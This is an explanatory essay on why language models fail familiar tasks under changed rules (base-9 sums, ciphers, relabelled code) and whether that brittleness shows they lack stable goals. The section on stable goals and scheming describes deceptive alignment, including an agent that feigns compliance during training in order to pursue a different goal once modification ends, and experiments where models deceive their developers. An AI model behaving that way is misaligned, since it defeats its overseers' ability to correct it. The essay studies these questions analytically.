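# Brittle task performance in language models and what it says about their goals

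## The argument from brittle performance to the absence of goals

Large language models often do well on a familiar task and then fail a slightly altered version of it. This is usually called brittleness, meaning a large change in performance after a change to the input that a general method would handle. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a thousand additions of two-digit numbers. It got every one right in base 10 but 23.4% right in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten (so 27 plus 35 makes 63, not 62). The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in both bases.

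Some people infer from such failures that language models have no goals. They reason that if a model only applies patterns that fit common inputs, it does not really pursue anything, and the fear that it might secretly work against its developers is misplaced. The commentator wendywee makes this argument in the blog post *Not a Mastermind*. Its evidence comes from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose team took standard planning problems that involve stacking blocks and replaced the familiar names of actions and objects with other labels. The structure of the problems stayed the same, and conventional planning software had no trouble with them, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. The post concludes that language models imitate planning, have no goals of their own and cannot deliberately scheme.

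The argument takes many steps to get from tests with relabelled blocks to the conclusion that language models lack goals. To see what supports each step, it helps to know how developers train these models and what "heuristic", "goal" and "scheming" mean.

### How developers train the models

Pre-training is the first of two main stages of training. At each point in a vast body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. Over many adjustments, the model acquires a wide range of skills. It gets far more practice on common text, such as numbers in base 10, than on rare text, such as numbers in base 9.

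The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning also trains reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

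*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a language model before reinforcement learning is not an optimizer, meaning a system that selects actions to bring about some result, and that developers have to train it to act as one. The argument from brittleness depends on how much of an aim carries over from one conversation to the next, which neither paper's description settles.

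### Heuristics and recitation

A heuristic is a rule or association that works on common inputs without computing the answer by a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found concrete examples by studying four models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, as they completed short sums such as "226 – 68 =". They first copied a model's internal activity on one sum into its processing of another, to see which parts of the network changed the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on these sums.

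Then they examined single neurons within those parts. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others activate when one of the two numbers being added or subtracted falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 fits several of these patterns, and each one raises its score slightly, so it ends up with the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic.

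They call this a "bag of heuristics". It differs from both the borrowing and carrying that children learn at school and a table of memorized sums. The team studied only sums that the models got right, so the mechanism can produce correct answers. It becomes unreliable when an input falls outside the patterns that its parts respond to.

Recitation, which is more direct, means producing an answer from memorized or frequent patterns instead of working it out. A pupil recites when she answers seven times eight from a memorized multiplication table instead of adding up seven eights. Unlike pure recall, heuristics can combine to answer a sum that never occurred in the training text. But both should fail when the rules of a task change, so we can't tell from a poor score in base 9 alone which of them produced the good score in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on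 a continuum and can coexist in one model, although their title presents them as alternatives.

### Stable goals and scheming

A stable goal is an outcome that a system keeps working towards across different contexts, wordings and obstacles. A system can behave purposefully within one task without having a stable goal. Suppose a user tells an assistant to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the assistant compares several sites and tries again when a page fails to load. The assistant is pursuing a goal, but that goal came from the request and may not last beyond the task.

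The alignment researcher Alex Turner described the stronger kind in *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023. Turner's example is a model that thinks about how to make more paperclips (a stock example of an arbitrary goal) even when the user is only asking about maths homework. Turner accepted that GPT-4 could sometimes plan, but saw planning as one of many routines that the model runs when a prompt calls for it, rather than as constant pursuit of a single goal. On this view, a model can plan without having a stable goal.

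A stable goal need not sit in one identifiable place inside the system. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a clean picture, in which a model has something like a slot that holds the goal and a separate engine that achieves whatever the slot contains. Putting a new goal in the slot would smoothly redirect the whole system. In the messy picture, the goal and the engine are not neatly divided. The definition of a stable goal used here fits either picture, because it concerns what the system keeps steering towards, not how its parts are arranged.

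Scheming, or deceptive alignment in older work, means behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains the logic with a toy case. An agent moves around a grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it heads for B on the first run, they change its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training ends without a change to its goal, and it can go to B on the remaining three. So an agent that knows all this, and wants to reach B as often as possible over the five runs, does best by going to A on the first two.

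The paper derives three conditions from this reasoning. The system must have an objective that extends across updates to its parameters. It must be able to model that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The argument from brittleness is directed at the first condition. An agent that cared only about its present run would gain nothing by waiting, so it would go straight to B, and the trainers would see this and correct it.

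Many researchers now use "scheming" more broadly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, uses it to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In several of the experiments it reviews, researchers supplied the goal in the prompt. In one, they told a model to achieve a certain goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. A model that deceives under those conditions may be zealously following an instruction, without having any goal of its own. The argument from brittleness is mainly about goals that a model has without being given them in the prompt.

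### The argument in five steps

1. Language models fail under changes to a task that a general method would survive.
2. So their success on the familiar version rests on heuristics tied to common inputs.
3. A system made of such heuristics has no stable goal.
4. Scheming needs a stable, long-range goal.
5. So scheming is unlikely in such systems.

The brittleness studies directly support step 1 and part of step 2. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about equally well under the usual rules and changed ones, while a model with a procedure tailored to the usual rules should do worse under changed ones. Performance dropped on task after task, but the models still beat chance on most of the changed tasks, so Wu and colleagues conclude only that success rests "at least in part" on procedures that do not transfer. Step 2 makes a stronger claim. Nikankin and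 colleagues come closer to supporting it because they observed the heuristics at work instead of inferring them from wrong answers. Their evidence covers simple arithmetic in models not specially trained for it, though they suggest that the finding could extend to other kinds of reasoning. Neither team draws a conclusion about goals, and Wu and colleagues want readers to interpret high test scores more carefully.

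Other people add step 3, but most of them do not infer it from brittle performance. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, hold that an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and that talk of its goals is a way of describing the resulting behaviour. They base this on the philosophy of mind and on how neural networks learn. In the dialogue, Turner saw no good evidence that scaling up language models would produce a goal that stays roughly the same across situations. Of these writers, only wendywee infers the absence of goals directly from failure on relabelled problems.

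Hägele and colleagues reach a related conclusion from different evidence. They point out that the standard story of a misaligned AI assumes a system that has the wrong objective and pursues it coherently over a long horizon. In their experiments, the longer models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became and the less they resembled the steady pursuit of a wrong target. They think future AI is more likely to cause occasional industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But they measured consistency across repeated attempts at the same task, and a model can be consistent in that sense while failing every sum in base 9.

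Step 4 comes from the theory of deceptive alignment and is the least disputed of the five. Carlsmith, who takes the risk of scheming seriously, also says the goals that might motivate it extend beyond the training episode. Hubinger and colleagues allow one exception in a footnote, where they say that a system might meet their first condition if it had some other way of gaining more by defecting later than now.

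Sceptics differ in how strongly they state step 5. *Not a Mastermind* states it as a flat impossibility. Belrose and Pope say that very little reason remains to worry about future schemers, but they mainly target a different argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because a schemer could have so many different goals. Turner, in a separate essay, limits the sceptical claim to models that went through pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and leaves aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. The words "in such systems" in step 5 therefore matter, because someone can be sceptical about chatbots without being sceptical about every agent built from the same technology. Accepting step 5 also does not mean that the models are safe. Even wendywee warns that a model which merely imitates scheming can do real harm.

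Critics make two main replies. The first is that the failures shrink as models become more capable, so a conclusion drawn from GPT-4 may not hold for its successors. The second is that being skilled at a task differs from pursuing a goal. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar distinction between a system's capability to perform an act and its propensity to attempt it.

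## Familiar tasks under changed rules

GPT-4's trouble with base 9 is one of many results from a study by Wu and colleagues. They took eleven tasks that language models can already do to some degree and changed a rule in each, but kept the method of solving it the same. They call the altered versions counterfactual tasks. In one, the model judges whether a chess opening is legal when the knights and bishops swap starting places. In others, it finds finger positions for chords on a retuned guitar or writes code that draws a house upside down. The team tested four models from early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2.

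### How the test works

The researchers treat a task as a function that takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* under a set of conditions *w*. For example, *x* might be "57 + 36", and *w* includes the number base. The default conditions are those behind most examples in ordinary text, such as base 10. A counterfactual task keeps *x* but changes *w* so that the correct *y* is different.

Here is how 57 + 36 works in base 9:

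1. In the right-hand column, 7 plus 6 makes thirteen. That is one nine with four left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 5 plus 3 plus the carried 1 makes nine. That is one nine with nothing left over, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, and the answer is 104.

In base 9, 57 + 36 = 104, which can be confirmed by converting to base 10. The base 9 number 57 is five nines plus seven, or 52, and 36 is three nines plus six, or 33. Their sum is 85, which is one 81, no nines and four ones, written 104 in base 9. Someone who forgets the instruction to use base 9 will answer 93, which isn't a valid base 9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

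Ordinary tests vary the input *x* and keep the rules *w* at their default. Varying *w* can show whether a model uses a general procedure or one tailored to base 10, but only if the changed task is about as hard as the original and the model interprets the change correctly.

Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much simpler question with the same description of the changed rule. For number bases, they asked which number follows a given one. Half of the 200 numbers ended in the highest digit of the base (in base 9, 20 follows 18) and half ended in 0 (21 follows 20). In base 9, a model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would get only the second half right, for a score of 50%.

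GPT-4 scored 90%, so it mostly interpreted base 9 correctly. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, about what a model counting in base 10 would get. They scored 0.2% and 2.2% on the base-9 sums, but this may show only that they misinterpreted the instruction. GPT-4's results are therefore the most informative of the four models'.

### GPT-4's scores

The team also gave GPT-4 two-digit sums in bases 8, 11 and 16. They left out any sum that has the same answer in base 10, such as 12 + 13, so the model could not get any right by adding in base 10. They ran the test with and without adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

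| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two digits, no step-by-step prompting | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Two digits, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Four digits, step by step | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two digits, step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

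Step-by-step prompting helped in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered GPT-4's score by 22 points in base 8. Wu and colleagues suggest that such reversals may happen because a model has memorized which answers go with which questions without learning how to derive them, so it makes more mistakes when it has to spell out a derivation.

Worked examples in the prompt helped much more. With sixteen of them, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right. But going from eight examples to sixteen added less than three points, so the researchers doubt that further examples would close the gap with base 10.

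The same pattern appears in programming. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, while languages such as MATLAB and R start from 1. The team invented a language called ThonPy, which is Python with numbering from 1, and asked GPT-4 what short programs would output. The comprehension check used one-line cases such as "qrstu"[4], which picks out the letter u in Python and t in ThonPy. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right. On the full programs, its accuracy was 73.5% under Python's rule and 24.8% under ThonPy's.

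The drop was even starker in chess, where GPT-4 judged 87.8% of ordinary openings correctly but only 53.6% after the knights and bishops swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 nevertheless answered every comprehension question about the new starting positions correctly. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the team rewrote the premises of logic puzzles to contradict common sense. A model might solve these puzzles by putting the original words back, and the researchers found no good way to prevent this.

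### Common and uncommon rules

Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 did far better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to base 10. Wu and colleagues think the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, because these bases are more common in text.

Models also did better with more common rule changes in other tasks. Of the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop-D, a popular alternative. When models had to place objects in a room under altered compass directions, swapping north and south usually hurt performance the least, and some plotting software similarly draws its vertical axis upside down. So the drop in performance depends on how rare the new rule is, as well as on the change itself. This is an instance of frequency sensitivity, which other researchers have since measured directly by varying how probable the right answer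 is.

GPT-4's scores in bases 8 and 16 also help answer the objection that the changed tasks are simply harder. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than in base 10. But by the same reasoning, base 16 should be harder than base 11, and base 8 harder than base 9, and GPT-4 scored higher on two-digit sums in the supposedly harder base of each pair.

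The objection has more force for some of the other tasks. To find the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key, a musician may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The task is also harder in the new key for a model that works this way. The researchers reply that relying on the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting to it.

### Evidence against pure recitation

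GPT-4 scored 23.4% on base-9 sums. It would have scored zero if it could only recite base-10 sums, because the team had removed every sum where the base-10 answer is also correct in base 9. Guessing would almost never produce the right number either. GPT-4 might have memorized some base-9 sums, but that would not easily explain why sixteen examples raised its score to 88.4%, since they cannot have contained the answers to a thousand different sums. The examples seem to have helped GPT-4 use a procedure it already had in some form.

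Wu and colleagues also found that, for most tasks, the models that did better on the default version also did better on the changed one. GPT-4's scores on the two versions of the card game SET also fell together as the task got harder. In SET, players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four attributes: colour, shape, shading and number. The changed rule requires exactly two of the three cards to match in number. When GPT-4 saw two of the cards and had to find the third, it succeeded 100% of the time under the normal rule and 61% under the changed one. When it saw one card, it scored 24% and 6%, and when it saw none, 15% and 3%.

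This suggests that some of the skill carries over between versions, and is a large part of why the team thinks reasoning and reciting coexist. But the correlation is weaker evidence than the base-9 scores, because hiding more cards makes the search longer for any player under any rule. The researchers also caution that the correlations need not be causal.

The researchers interpret the scores for longer sums as a sign of memorization. From two-digit to four-digit addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 15 points in base 10 and by much larger proportions in the other bases. They reason that a model's accuracy should fall only slightly on longer sums if it has memorized the answers, and much more if it hasn't.

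But a general procedure with occasional errors could produce a similar contrast. Suppose a model gets each column right with some fixed probability. Its score on four-digit sums will then be about the square of its score on two-digit sums. For base 9, this predicts 14.9%, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%, so the base-9 decline gives no reason to prefer memorization over unreliable column addition. In bases 11 and 16, the same calculation predicts about 32% and 55%, but GPT-4 scored about 9% in both, so a fixed error rate cannot fully explain those declines.

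### Competence and performance

Most adults would also make mistakes if they had to add in base 9 at speed. Wu and colleagues address this with the distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is what someone knows how to do, and performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion with limited time and attention. The researchers expect that people have the competence to adapt to new rules, even if they sometimes need ample time to show it, but they did not test any people.

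The same distinction applies to models. A low score may mean that a model has no general procedure, or that it has one and failed to use it properly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have given the models too little room to work through the tasks. They note that worked examples might provide some of that room, but a sizeable gap remained even with them. However, GPT-4 in 2023 was not a reasoning model.

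Even reasoning models do not always think for long enough. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained to reason by imitating a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They asked questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly wrote a short, direct solution without checking it. When the researchers forced the solution to begin with a word like "Okay", the models tended to go back over their steps, and performance rose by up to 60%. Since "Okay" carries no information about base 7, the models must already have had some of the needed ability. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of a country, the longer style made their answers worse.

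How competent a model appears can depend on how many attempts it gets. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts.

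These two figures are consistent, since an 8% chance of success, repeated independently 32 times, gives a 93% chance of at least one success. So the model seems to have had a small chance on nearly every sum. If it had memorized 8% of the sums and always failed on the rest, extra attempts would not have helped. This suggests that the model has a method it can apply to any of these sums but usually gets wrong. A user who receives 32 different answers still doesn't know which one is correct.

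The models still failed some problems when given more attempts. All eight solved every base-10 addition within 32 attempts, whatever the length, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved, more than for any other combination of base and operation. The smallest model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Liu and colleagues warn that 32 failures do not prove that a model can never solve a problem, and they also capped the length of each answer. But they found no sign of a hidden ability to solve these remaining problems, unlike with the three-digit sums.

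### Small models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can do much worse on mathematics problems when a rule is changed, even though rewarding correct answers might be expected to favour general methods over habits. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which they had trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace a rule that each problem relied on with an invented one, state the new rule in the question and work out the new answer. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

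In one problem, the new rule is to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The model has to evaluate (3*x* − 2) / (*x* − 2) when *x* is 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 times −2, which is −6, and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and answered 1. In another problem, the model has to find the number of divisors of 12 by adding 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. It factorized 12 correctly but still multiplied, and answered 6 instead of 5.

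Flawed questions do not explain the drop. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable. But Chen and colleagues report no comprehension check for this test, so the models may have failed some problems because they overlooked the new rule, not because they were unable to apply it. They also report no scores on the altered problems from before the reinforcement learning, so their results show that the trained models were brittle but not whether the training made them more or less brittle.

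They take the failures as proof that the model is a pattern-matching engine that recites what it knows. That goes too far, because the larger model applied the invented rule correctly in two out of five problems. Their claim is about reasoning, and they do not address whether the models have goals.

A model's wrong answer can reveal more than its score. In the two examples above, the model gave exactly the answer that the old rule produces, as expected if it were reciting. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) records a different kind of error from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Asked to add 411 and 421200 in base 5, it answered 422211 instead of 422111. Ordinary base-10 addition would have given 421611. DeepSeek-V3 had carried as base 5 requires but got one digit wrong. One case proves little, but a model that makes this kind of mistake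 is following the new rule imperfectly, while the Qwen model was not following it at all.

### What is known about frontier models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the base-9 sums on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest substitute is a test similar to ThonPy, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave eleven models, which they describe as frontier models, programs in a simplified version of C and a complete formal statement of the language's rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one condition they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In another they replaced the symbols with characters from a rare script, whose meanings the models could learn only from the rules.

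Under the normal rules, the best accuracy was about 90%. It dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points when the team changed the symbols and moved to more complex programs. That drop does not isolate the effect of the new meanings, because the programs also got longer, from a median of 19 lines in the simplest set to almost 800 in the most complex, and models have more chances to make mistakes in a long program under any rules. When the models had to write out every step of a program's execution, the best managed only 35%.

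Some of the same researchers then tried an easier task to see whether long calculations were to blame. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict only whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule it had broken. Changing what the symbols mean can change the answer. For example, dividing by zero is an error, but the same line is harmless if the division sign means multiplication. The models still did especially badly when the symbols had new meanings, which makes it less likely that the length of the required answer explains the earlier failures. The team tested openly available coding models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

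Newer commercial models have been tested with changed facts instead of changed rules. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answered questions from database tables, some of which contained altered facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up an altered entry. It lost 10 points on questions that required more complex reasoning, such as combining tables, and 19 on the hardest level. The lookup questions work much like a comprehension check, showing that the model can read and accept the altered fact. The model had trouble holding on to that fact through several steps. Stronger models did better on the multi-step questions, but they too lost accuracy when the facts changed.

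*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests even newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first and second but were still far from perfect. But it uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, because the models had to trace the consequences of imagined events in open-ended answers. These questions have no familiar version that can be solved the same way, so the scores measure how well a model handles hypotheticals, not how much its performance drops when a rule changes.

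## Rare answers and rare tasks

GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 than in base 9, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to how often each base occurs in text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a more general prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*. Pre-training gives a model more practice on common words and tasks, so they expected probability to affect its answers even when only one answer is correct and probability should be irrelevant. They compare this to back pain in humans, who walk on two legs with a mammalian spine that evolved for four. The "embers" in the title are the after-effects of autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it.

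McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, when the task is common and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They meant that improbable answers, rare tasks and improbable inputs are harder for models, not impossible. They use a language model's "goal" to mean next-word prediction, the task it is trained to do, and make no claim about outcomes that the model itself pursues.

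### Ciphers, acronyms and Pig Latin

The main test was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places, whatever the message is.

The team took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by swapping in unexpected words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and an even less probable set by shuffling the words in those sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The team checked that the coded messages, which all looked like gibberish, were about equally improbable across the three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from the probability of the answers.

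GPT-4 showed the same pattern in other tasks. Pig Latin, a children's code, moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The team invented a rare variant that adds "uv" instead.

| Task | Common or probable version | GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Rare or improbable version | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentences | 51 | Shuffled words | 13 |
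| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentences | 97 | Shuffled words | 53 |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | Ordinary sentences | 83 | Shuffled words | 28 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Answer is a common word | 76 | Answer is a rare word | 67 |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
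| Apply a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |
| Turn English into Pig Latin | "ay" ending | 39 | "uv" ending | 13 |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the internet has many worked examples of it. The other function has no special use.

GPT-4's difficulty with reverse alphabetical order was not caused by sorting backwards in itself. When it sorted numbers, it scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, while alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse.

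The clearest result came from varying the cipher's shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common in text because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift from 1 to 25 except the three common ones.

The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. The large exception was giving the birthdays of public figures. No method can derive a birthday from a name, so the model can answer correctly only by guessing or if that person appeared in its training data.

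The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added results for Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general way of decoding, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

### How a common word can beat the right one

GPT-4's mistakes help to explain these results. The team changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, put the sentences into the cipher, and asked GPT-4 to decode them. One of the changed sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl", and across the set it gave the familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

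McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to combine new evidence with what was probable beforehand. Applied to the cipher, it reads:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the coded message. On the right, the first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text before seeing the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the prior makes no difference. But a neural network learns from examples and rarely rules out any answer completely, so the prior helps to choose between several possible answers.

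Here is how that works with invented numbers:

1. The model decodes the last word imperfectly, and the evidence favours "owl" over "own" by 4 to 1.
2. After "a bridge of their", the word "own" is 20 times as probable as "owl".
3. The two ratios pull in opposite directions, and 20 divided by 4 is 5. So "own" wins by 5 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer.
4. Now suppose the model works through the letters more carefully, and the evidence for "owl" rises to 400 to 1.
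5. The prior still favours "own" by 20 to 1. But 400 divided by 20 is 20, so "owl" wins by 20 to 1.

The bias is as strong at the end as at the start, but it now seldom changes the answer. Even a small bias adds up over a whole sentence, though. If the model has a 20 in 21 chance of getting each of ten unexpected words right, it gets all ten right only about 61% of the time. Shuffled sentences consist almost entirely of unexpected words, which may be why the model has so much trouble with them.

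A model that can hardly decode a shift cipher can rely only on its prior for which text is likely. GPT-4 once received a message, encoded with a shift of 10, about a doctor of humanities who founded a university. It answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which is very probable text but unrelated to the message.

The same account covers rare tasks. A model has seen fewer examples of them, so its evidence is weaker. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should look as if it stored these two factors and multiplied them, not that it does so.

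### Working through the letters

If better evidence can overcome the prior, a model should do better when it writes out its steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Without the steps it got nothing right for most shifts, and with them it averaged 32%. Even with the steps, its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 26% to 70%.

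Accuracy also depended on how many steps each letter took. A shift of 25 can be undone in one step, because moving back 25 letters gives the same result as moving forward one. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. A real procedure would produce this pattern if each step had some chance of going wrong, but a table of memorized answers would not. The exception was again the popular shift of 13, where accuracy jumped even though it takes the most steps.

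Because the steps were visible, the researchers could see when the prior overrode them. In their example, a model correctly works out the letters S, T, A and Z and then writes "STAY". With a shift of 4 and improbable words, GPT-4 worked out all the letters correctly in 21 of 100 cases, but its final answer was wrong in 14 of those 21. With probable words, it worked out all the letters correctly in 26 cases, and its final answer was wrong in 7 of them. The bias could also lead GPT-4 to the right word despite a mistake in the letters, which happened in 34 of 100 cases with probable words and in 1 of 100 with improbable words.

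The researchers also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. It scored almost perfectly, so it had the core abilities the cipher requires. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that its written-out reasoning reflects both memorization and "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning".

The steps helped only if GPT-4 wrote them down. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but print an asterisk instead, it did about as well as it had with no steps.

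### A reasoning model on the same tests

GPT-4 wrote out steps because it was prompted to. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, to write them out. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1 on part of their original set of tests.

The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy in all four tasks tested: the cipher, Pig Latin, word reversal and swapping articles such as "the" with the word before them. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers, which were shuffled sentences, to 92% for the most probable. o1 did much better than GPT-4, which ranged from 13% to 51%, but its gap between the least and most probable answers was no smaller, at 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38.

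Rare tasks gave a different result. The team compared common and rare variants of five tasks: ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear functions and sorting. Earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare variants, but o1 scored about the same on both variants of each task. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

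That might mean that how common a task is doesn't affect o1's performance, or only that the tests had become too easy to show a difference. The second possibility is called a ceiling effect. If two pupils both get full marks in an easy exam, the examiner has to set harder questions to find out which of them is better.

The team did this for two of the tasks. They made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. o1 then did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the cipher, they compared shifts of 13 and 12 on sentences that varied in probability. o1 scored about the same on both shifts with ordinary sentences, but did better with a shift of 13 when the sentences were less probable.

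Bayes' rule may explain why the gap in the cipher appeared only there. The prior favours the right answer when the message is an ordinary sentence, which can make up for unreliable decoding, but it favours a wrong answer when the message is improbable, so any weakness in the decoding shows.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias. Like other language models, the model may favour probable text as it writes. Or, when it compares several lines of reasoning, it may favour the one whose answer looks more plausible.

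### Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it contained, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty that still works when accuracy is at its maximum. In all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens on the rare variants of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, although its accuracy was nearly identical. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, the token counts for the common and rare variants were almost the same.

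In terms of the "owl" example, o1 may need to gather more evidence before it settles on the right answer. But a long chain of reasoning isn't necessarily useful. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, including Kambhampati, whose relabelled block problems feature in the argument from brittleness, 2025) tested this with a small model trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The model learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a route. The number of steps A* needs exactly measures how hard a maze is.

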